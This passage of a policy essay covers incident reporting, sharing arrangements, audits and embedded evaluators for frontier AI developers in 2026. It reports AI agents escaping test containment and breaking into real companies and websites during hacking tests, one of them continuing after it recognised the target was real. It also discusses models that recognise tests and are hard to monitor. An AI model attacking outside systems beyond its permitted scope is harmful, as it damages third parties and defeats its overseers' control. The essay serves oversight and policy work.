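A deadline can run from the event, from the first suspicion, or from when the developer confirms what happened. If it runs from the event, a developer that finds out late has already missed it. If it runs from confirmation, as in New York, notices will contain fewer mistakes, but a developer can gain time by investigating slowly. A deadline that runs from suspicion is harder to delay, but some notices will turn out to be wrong.

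On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified all three incidents the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Under a 72-hour deadline, Anthropic would have been roughly on time if the deadline ran from confirmation, but a day late if it ran from suspicion.

An early notice can't contain a full explanation. The Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished investigation will lead to unreliable reports. Under the EU code, developers instead submit a short first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Rival developers could report to each other in the same stages, with a first notice that gives only the known facts and the steps recipients should take at once.

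Every notice should also give the dates of the event and its discovery. For example, the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal happened in June and became public in September, but we can't tell from those dates whether OpenAI would have met a 72-hour deadline, because the deadline would depend on when the company found out.

### Whether a 72-hour notice would have prevented Meta's break-in

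Four developers had break-ins during tests run by Irregular, which says that they all came from the same underlying problem. The order of events was roughly as follows:

- **April:** The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents takes place.
- **May:** Gemini breaks into three companies.
- **9 July:** Meta releases its Muse Spark 1.1 model, as reported by Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.
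- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, which had a separate cause.
- **23–27 July:** Anthropic searches its records, finds the break-ins and tells Irregular.
- **Late July:** Irregular notifies the relevant developers.
- **30 July:** Anthropic publishes its account.
- **4–5 August:** OpenAI and then Meta disclose break-ins during Irregular's tests, as set out by Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*.
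- **18 September:** Google confirms the Gemini case.

The date when Meta's model breached the third-party company is unclear. The statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* gives no date, and the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* uses 5 August, the day of the disclosure. The model's release on 9 July suggests an earlier date, because Irregular tests models mainly before they go on sale. But the breach could have happened after the release, so any answer about prevention is an inference.

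Given when the incidents were discovered, a notice to peers would almost certainly have come too late. If the deadline had been counted from 24 July, when Anthropic confirmed its incidents, the notice would have been due by 27 July. If Meta's test took place before 9 July, that was more than two weeks too late. If the test took place later, the notice could have helped for a few days at most, since Irregular says it had resolved the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

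The result would be different if someone had noticed the Gemini break-ins as they happened. Even if the last one had been on 31 May, a 72-hour notice would have reached Meta by 3 June, five weeks before it released Muse Spark 1.1. If Meta had not yet run its own test, it could then have checked the internet connection first. Similarly, noticing Anthropic's April incident promptly could have protected the companies that Gemini entered in May.

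But no reporting deadline could have made up for how late these incidents were discovered. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until its July review, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

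To remedy this, rules could require developers to check, within a set number of days after every hacking test, whether the model had connected to any address outside the exercise. This is a simpler question than whether an action looks suspicious. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Developers would also need to keep their records, and GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data they must preserve.

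When one developer reports a fault, the others should also have to search their own records for it. This happened informally in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review at Anthropic that began two days later and found all three incidents within another day. Meta then learned of its own break-in from Irregular. News from a rival can help developers find old break-ins even when it comes too late to prevent new ones. This matters to the victims, because Irregular says that models from several of its customers attacked the same real website, and its owner could have closed the gaps before the next attack if it had known about the first.

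### Who receives the report

The victim should be told first, because it can change its passwords and find out what the intruder took. A supplier whose product contributed to the incident should be told at the same time. In the 2026 cases, Irregular was better placed than any developer to warn the other developers, because it knew who had used the faulty exercise. Contracts with testing firms should therefore require them to warn all affected customers, without naming the customer that found the fault.

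Reports to the state reach an authority with legal powers, but not the competitors who may have the same problem. Publication reaches everyone and lets outsiders check the account, but a company will be less candid in public than in a confidential notice. Direct notices between rivals are fast, but they leave out anyone who hasn't signed the reporting agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a confidential channel. All of its members signed the agreement that set it up, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) lists three categories of information:

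- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to act autonomously.

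Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. The announcement does not mention any event that obliges a member to share, or any deadline for sharing.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests fit these categories poorly. The models were the attackers, so the break-ins were not threats to a model in the agreement's sense. Anthropic attributes its own cases more to a failure in the test setup and operations than to a flaw in the model, and says that Claude used only basic techniques. A member could have reported the break-ins as examples of offensive hacking, but a reluctant one could have argued that the agreement didn't apply. A mandatory version of the agreement needs a fourth category for containment failures, including those caused by suppliers.

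The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange works. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

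These claims are plausible and specific enough to suggest real activity, but the Forum hasn't published the agreement's text, and its update omits the number of reports. Outsiders can't check whether one member supplied most of the material, whether any member reported its own accident, or whether a member that shares nothing faces any consequence.

### Reporting an attack and reporting a failure

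In April 2026 the press reported that Forum members were sharing information about distillation by outside firms. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Meserole told Congress in June that it can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He cited warnings about distillation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had issued within eleven days of one another in February.

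Members have a shared interest in reporting distillation. The developer that reports it is the injured party, so the report is unlikely to embarrass it or expose it to a lawsuit. If the warning helps a rival block the same outsider, the reporting developer also benefits, because the outsider has fewer models to copy from. A developer that reports its own failure gets no such immediate benefit. The April sharing is good evidence that competitors can exchange sensitive information through a common channel, but very weak evidence that they would use that channel to admit an accident.

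The summer's disclosures are better evidence, but they are mixed. Anthropic searched its own records and published its findings, including the unflattering detail that one model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. But OpenAI's disclosure had already drawn attention to the problem, and Anthropic had to tell the affected organisations anyway. Google made no public announcement for about seven weeks after Irregular's notices. It is unknown whether either company told its rivals privately.

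Some members of any exchange will be tempted to receive reports without giving any. Urgent warnings should still go to every member, because it is risky to withhold a warning about a fault that could let a dangerous model escape. Members that don't contribute should instead lose access to test datasets, detailed analyses and other material that is useful but not urgent.

It is also hard to tell which members are withholding reports, because a careful developer may have little to report. Requiring each member to declare every quarter what it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing, would work better than requiring a minimum number of reports, which would only encourage trivial ones. An auditor could then test the declaration against the company's records, and falsely declaring that it found nothing would itself be a breach.

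Developers outside the Forum also need a way to take part. xAI was not among the six members that Meserole listed in June, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, has separately proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the exchange's draft principles include confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and independent governance in which no single company controls the findings. A group this large could spread lessons widely, but members would probably disclose less to it than to a small group of companies with similar secrets.

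### What the report contains

A first notice should let its recipients decide whether they have the same problem. They need to know what the model did, how it got past its limits, which supplier or software was involved, how to search for the same fault, and which safeguards the developer had turned off for the test. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorised weaker safeguards during testing, as well as its containment and real-time detection of anomalies.

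The fuller report should contain enough detail for someone else to check it. Irregular's account explains the cause of the break-ins at some length. But Woodward, a critic quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, objects that it gives no dates, names nobody responsible for the corrections, and offers no criteria for verifying them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular also said it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, though Google's case did not come out until September. Giving an auditor a confidential list of affected customers would have exposed that discrepancy.

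Reports need a separate section on victims. Ball (2026), in *Meta Promised a Full Retrospective*, complained in September that Meta had written only fifteen words about the website that its model breached. At minimum, the section would cover what the model accessed or copied, when the owner was told, and whether the developer had helped repair the damage.

Some details should not go to everyone. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, the Hugging Face attack used a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. Technical details of an unrepaired flaw should go first to whoever can fix it, because each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. Rivals can meanwhile receive instructions for protecting themselves. Full transcripts of a model's actions are also sensitive, since they may contain stolen passwords or reveal how capable the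 model is. Irregular recommends that companies agree in advance on a framework for sharing such evidence, which would avoid negotiations during an emergency.

### What recipients may do with it

The Frontier Model Forum allows members to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, planning their response to incidents, improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and creating training data that closes known safety gaps. These limits reassure a sender that its rivals won't use a warning for product research.

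They are difficult to enforce, however. An engineer who has learned how a rival's safeguard failed can't forget it when working on a commercial product, and better safeguards help sell the product. It is more dependable to leave out anything that recipients don't need, and to have the Forum or an auditor remove the sender's name where the warning is useful without it.

Senders also worry that regulators or plaintiffs will use a report against them. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to other reporting duties. GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. But complete immunity would let a developer shield a serious accident from regulators and plaintiffs by telling its rivals about it first.

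The agreement can avoid this by protecting the notice and leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. A 72-hour notice to rivals will often go out before a developer has decided whether California's 15-day duty applies. The contract should say that sending the notice neither admits that the incident is reportable under state law nor excuses the developer from reporting it to the state if it is. The contract can't bind regulators or courts, so a safe harbour against either would need legislation.

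## Choosing who does the checking

If a developer reports every quarter that it searched its records and found no break-ins, its rivals have little reason to believe it unless an outsider can also check the records. That outsider could be a rival, an auditor the developer pays, a body the whole industry funds, or a state agency.

| | A rival | An auditor the developer pays | A body the industry funds | A state agency |
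|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High, since it builds similar models | High in some fields, but auditors are scarce | Could be high if it pays well | Varies by country |
| Independence | Doesn't need the developer's favour, but gains if it fails | Weak if the developer can replace it | Free of any one developer, less free of its largest funders | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians |
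| Access | Usually the model alone | As deep as the contract allows | As deep as members agree | Deep if a law compels it |
| Leakage of secrets | High risk | Lower risk, unless the auditor also serves rivals | One body holds everyone's secrets | Low risk of reaching rivals, some risk of theft or use by the state |
| Cost | Staff time on both sides | Roughly $300,000 to several million dollars | Substantial, but shared | Taxpayers' money and the developer's staff time |

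A rival's engineers know better than almost anyone how a model like their own can fail, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. But a rival profits if its findings delay another developer's release, so the developer being checked may suspect it of exaggerating. The rival's engineers also can't forget what they learn about that developer's methods. Both problems get worse the more access the engineers have to the company's internal work, so a rival is better suited to testing a finished model than to reading internal records.

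An auditor that builds no models has no competitive stake in the result, but it may want the developer's business again next year. Skilled auditors are also hard to find. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate by Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues point out that secrets can pass between developers that share an auditor. They suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.

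A body funded by the whole industry could afford more specialists. According to The Straits Times, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026 and wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for talent and computing power. No single developer could dismiss such a body, but its largest funders could still write rules that suit themselves. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

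A state agency doesn't depend on developers for money, and a law can give it access that they would otherwise refuse. The US government has mostly asked for access instead of requiring it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 requests a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Industry insiders doubt that the federal testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has enough expertise or money to examine the newest models. Those insiders may prefer a checker of their own, but a shortage of specialists in government is plausible when AI companies pay so much more.

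Political control is a separate concern, because a developer may hesitate to tell an agency everything if the same government can halt its sales for reasons unrelated to safety. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says the shutdown of the Fable 5 model, about a month before Hassabis made his proposal, showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

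### How much an audit can establish

In a January 2026 proposal, Miles Brundage and his co-authors define an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. An auditor who found that a company had kept every promise would still have to ask whether the promises were good enough. They say the audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

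Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest, which they call an abstraction error. The summer's break-ins provide an example. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the setup ChatGPT customers use. An auditor who examined only that product could have given it a good report while far more dangerous agents ran elsewhere in the company.

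A finding can also go out of date. If a developer replaces a safety filter or gives a model a new tool the week after an audit, the finding applies to a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a major training run, release or incident, and monitor a model's everyday behaviour automatically.

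The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the result.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can miss | Ready, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
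| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Everything inside all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
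| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods unknown to expert designers | Possibly late 2027 |

The researchers based their dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They think that very high-stakes purposes, such as verifying cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China, may eventually require AAL-4, and that domestic regulation could require it too.

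For two competing companies, the biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness, such as a safety test that nobody ran properly, and can repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it chose only the flattering results. But the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so the auditor may have almost no chance of detecting a secret training run. An AAL-2 audit can reassure a company that doubts only its rival's competence, but a company that doubts its rival's honesty needs AAL-3, which the researchers considered very difficult at the time.

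The rules on independence also become stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires little more than a declaration of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors must disclose their terms, earn income from a range of clients, and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so even $5 million a year would be at most 2.5% of its average yearly investment. A leading developer can therefore afford the deepest audit, and is likely to worry more about leaks, delays and embarrassing findings.

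### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders much deeper access than earlier testers had. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces Amodei's 12 September announcement that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

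One argument for embedding evaluators within a developer is that models are getting better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. An embedded evaluator can examine how a model behaved during ordinary training and internal work, and ask the staff who saw it.

Anthropic later agreed detailed terms with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic's staff may share almost any information with them except user data, legal material and details of model architecture. METR will publish an analysis of risk levels, incidents or practices. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to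 redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance.

Fixed categories protect METR better than a general right to edit. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Excluding architecture could matter because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR might see that monitoring had become less reliable without being able to find out why. The agreement could instead let one or two METR employees see the relevant design details without taking copies.

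Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic has also approached SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, and Hugging Face. Anthropic plans to sort evaluators into three tiers, according to their access and whether they need permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own first agreements in November. ITPro lists a different task for each of the four evaluators:

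- **Apollo Research**, in its search for covertly disobedient models, receives training data, examples of flagged behaviour and records of OpenAI's interventions.
- **METR** runs two assessments, covering alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- **Transluce** looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire** works at OpenAI and analyses models during training to find faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.

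OpenAI says evaluators can, depending on the task, see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Goodfire mainly helps the developer improve its models, so its role is more like a consultant's than an auditor's. None of the four tasks, as ITPro describes them, covers protection against theft or how OpenAI decides to release a model. Even with four good reports, outsiders could therefore still make the kind of abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe.

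METR's terms at Anthropic seem to meet AAL-2 and exceed it in places. Six people with employee-like access can see more than samples, and METR meets one AAL-3 condition by not taking payment from AI companies. But AAL-3 auditors can examine everything, including model architecture. To reach AAL-3, the terms would also have to last for years, and because they are voluntary, Anthropic could choose not to renew them.

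### Whether a matched pledge is reciprocal

Amodei made his pledge without waiting for other companies, and Altman followed, so Anthropic and OpenAI now do roughly the same thing. This isn't strictly a reciprocal obligation, because Anthropic didn't make its evaluators' access conditional on OpenAI doing the same, and neither company promised the other anything. If OpenAI ended its evaluators' access, Anthropic's pledge would still stand, and Anthropic would have no contract to enforce.

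An unconditional pledge also gives the rival less reason to keep its own. If Anthropic will keep its evaluators anyway, OpenAI doesn't lose Anthropic's cooperation by falling short of its own pledge. OpenAI's remaining reasons to keep its promise are its reputation, the possibility of new laws and pressure from its own staff.

The two pledges may also differ in content. Amodei promised permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI called its November agreements a first stage, with further embedded work to come in the longer term. NPR's report on evaluators described Altman only as interested in an arrangement like Anthropic's. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say it is following Anthropic even if Anthropic has gone further.

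The companies could make the duty reciprocal with a short contract in which each promises to keep a minimum number of evaluators in place, with access to a listed set of systems and the right to publish. METR works with both companies, so it could certify to each one every quarter that the other still met those terms, without passing on anything it had seen. If one company fell short, the other could withhold something useful to its rival, such as its detailed safety analyses. Dismissing its own evaluators in response would be a mistake, because then nobody would be watching either company.

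### Checkers who need the developer's goodwill

Critics of the autumn arrangements object mainly that the developers choose the evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

The time evaluators receive supports him. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio ended up with four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted for their working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

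An evaluator could refuse such terms, but the developer might then find a less demanding one or release the model without an outside test. Evaluators would have a stronger position if they all refused to sign off on work below an agreed minimum. A contract between developers could have the same effect by requiring each of them to give evaluators at least 20 business days, so that no company fell behind its competitors by allowing enough time. The US government requests a month of access, which is roughly as long.

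Other business with a developer can compromise a checker even when the audit fee is fair. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and have since run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases about that work didn't address the possible conflict. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it could hurt sales that another part of their firm is trying to make.

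A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria seem to be similar, since Punto Informatico's examples of what would compromise an evaluator's independence include owning shares in the developer or receiving its funding. Accenture is very unlikely to meet that test, but Anthropic may intend the strictest rules for only one of its three tiers. Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry hasn't yet settled standards for access, reporting and funding.

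Nonprofits also have ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. These disclosures count in its favour, but they also show how hard it is to find someone who understands frontier models and has no connection to the people who build them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

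It isn't possible to remove every personal tie between auditors and developers, so it makes more sense to concentrate on those that involve money or future contracts. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone they don't control could assign the auditors. An auditor that criticised a developer would still get work the next year, because that developer would have no say in who was assigned.

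### Making the checker pay for its mistakes

Several bills would license private auditors but still let developers hire them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations", which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed firm.

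LawAI's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. A developer would have to insure against harm its AI might do to others, and the insurer would assess the developer before setting a price. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor has usually collected its fee by the time anyone finds out.

Suppose an accident would cost $500 million and a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year. The insurer needs $5 million a year just to cover the expected loss. If weak controls raise the chance to 3%, it needs $15 million. An insurer that fails to notice the weak controls loses $10 million a year on average, so it could sensibly spend a few million on a thorough audit. The developer also saves money by improving its controls. The insurer's incentive resembles the one in Bova et al.'s scheme, in which auditors lose their payment if they miss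 unsafe behaviour.

Insurance works best for fairly common accidents with identifiable victims, which are not the frontier AI accidents that worry people most. If an escaped swarm caused the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears, it could bankrupt the insurer, so the insurer would have no reason to charge for losses beyond its own capital. Insurers also have little history for estimating such risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about excluding AI-related risks, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover them.

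A near miss inside a company produces no insurance claim, so the insurer may never hear of it. Insurers also compete for developers' business, which could tempt them to ask fewer questions. Mandatory insurance would therefore be a useful addition to an audit duty, especially for harm to third parties such as Hugging Face, but rivals would still need somebody to check for risky conduct that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

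### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company relies on employees to explain what the records mean and where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too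 much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that an internal investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them.

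The researchers give a different account in their open letter, saying they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, as covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its partnerships, particularly the one with METR. That hasn't happened so far, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR.

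Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. An evaluator might then get every document it asked for and still miss a problem that an engineer would once have mentioned in conversation.

A company can reduce this uncertainty by listing in the access agreement what employees may discuss with evaluators and promising not to penalize anyone for answering questions within those limits. If the company dismisses someone who worked with an evaluator, it should have to explain why in writing to an independent director. The director could then tell the evaluator whether the dismissal was related to the evaluator's work, without revealing genuine secrets.

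### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a shared organisation to set the rules for these checks. Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of Hassabis's July proposal. In his version, most board members would be independent, and developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to sell a model in the United States.

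Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded body that polices US brokerage firms. A federal regulator supervises FINRA, which can fine a firm or expel it. Expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong.

The plan that emerged in September lacks that legal backing. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

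Besides writing reporting rules and accrediting auditors, the authority would support outside testing before release and work out how developers should keep promises they have already made. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, how to divide that work with CAISI, or what the membership rules would be. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could fall under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

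The companies also have not said how the authority would enforce its rules. If it could only expel members, an expelled developer could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt more if large customers, insurers or government buyers required membership. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public purchasing, which would create that kind of pressure without a new regulator.

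They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. The planned authority would do some of the same work, but the companies under audit would have set it up, and its accreditation rules could determine which evaluators they get. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was among the names under discussion for scientific adviser, although the planners hadn't approached everyone on the list. If she took the post, she would need to recuse herself from any decision about accrediting METR or its competitors.

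The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and most of what is public about it still comes from the September reports. By late November, political attention had moved towards legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals that include independent monitors for AI companies. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require developers to embed outside evaluators (*‘Beyond our control’*, The Business Times). A law could give the authority the backing it lacks by requiring developers to use auditors the authority had accredited, or it could make the authority unnecessary by giving the work to a state agency.

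### What the White House accord requires

Meanwhile, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 have to find auditors without a common body to accredit them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that sets out four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor models during training and use, particularly for abilities related to hacking and to biological or chemical threats, and prevent them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
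2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

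The third layer leaves each company a lot of choice. The words "auditor or evaluator" could cover a team with years of access or a firm that spends a few weeks on one set of controls. The accord sets no minimum access and doesn't require the company to publish the findings. The same terms apply to Nvidia and Anthropic, despite their different businesses.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps. The wording, as CNA reports it, varies in strength:

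| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

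A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have only 31 days before its board committee is due to meet. That might be enough for a short AAL-1 audit, but not for AAL-2, which takes months. The auditor would also start before the company's minimum standards were due, so it might have little to measure the controls against. OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed than a company starting from nothing, because they already have evaluators at work.

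The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for missing a deadline, so none of these dates is legally binding. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

A contract between a developer and its auditor is binding, but normally only those two can enforce it. They can also agree to weaken it without telling anyone. To rely on OpenAI's audit, Anthropic would need a right under OpenAI's contract with the auditor, such as prompt notice if OpenAI restricted the auditor's access or ended the work early. OpenAI could ask for the same right in return, and each company would then have an obligation to its rival that the accord doesn't require.

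## Testing a rival's models

Even with rights under OpenAI's contract with its auditor, Anthropic would be relying on the auditor's work. In a cross-test, each company's own staff would examine the other's models. The two companies tried this in the summer of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the procedure is still a useful template.

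### How the 2025 exercise worked

Each company wrote a paper about the other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. The exercise had six steps:

1. **Agree the scope.** Both companies tested only models already on sale. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They wanted to know what harmful things a model might try to do, and left aside how often the opportunity would arise in real life.
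2. **Grant access.** Each company used the other's public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model.
3. **Relax some safeguards.** Each developer turned off some filters that sit outside the model and would have interfered with the tests.
4. **Run in-house tests.** Each tester used the tests it already ran on its own models, with few changes.
5. **Let the other side respond.** The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.
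6. **Publish in parallel.** Testing ended in early July, and both papers came out on 27 August.

Each tester also published its own models' results on the same tests. That made it harder to embarrass a rival with a test that the tester's own models would fail.

### What the companies found

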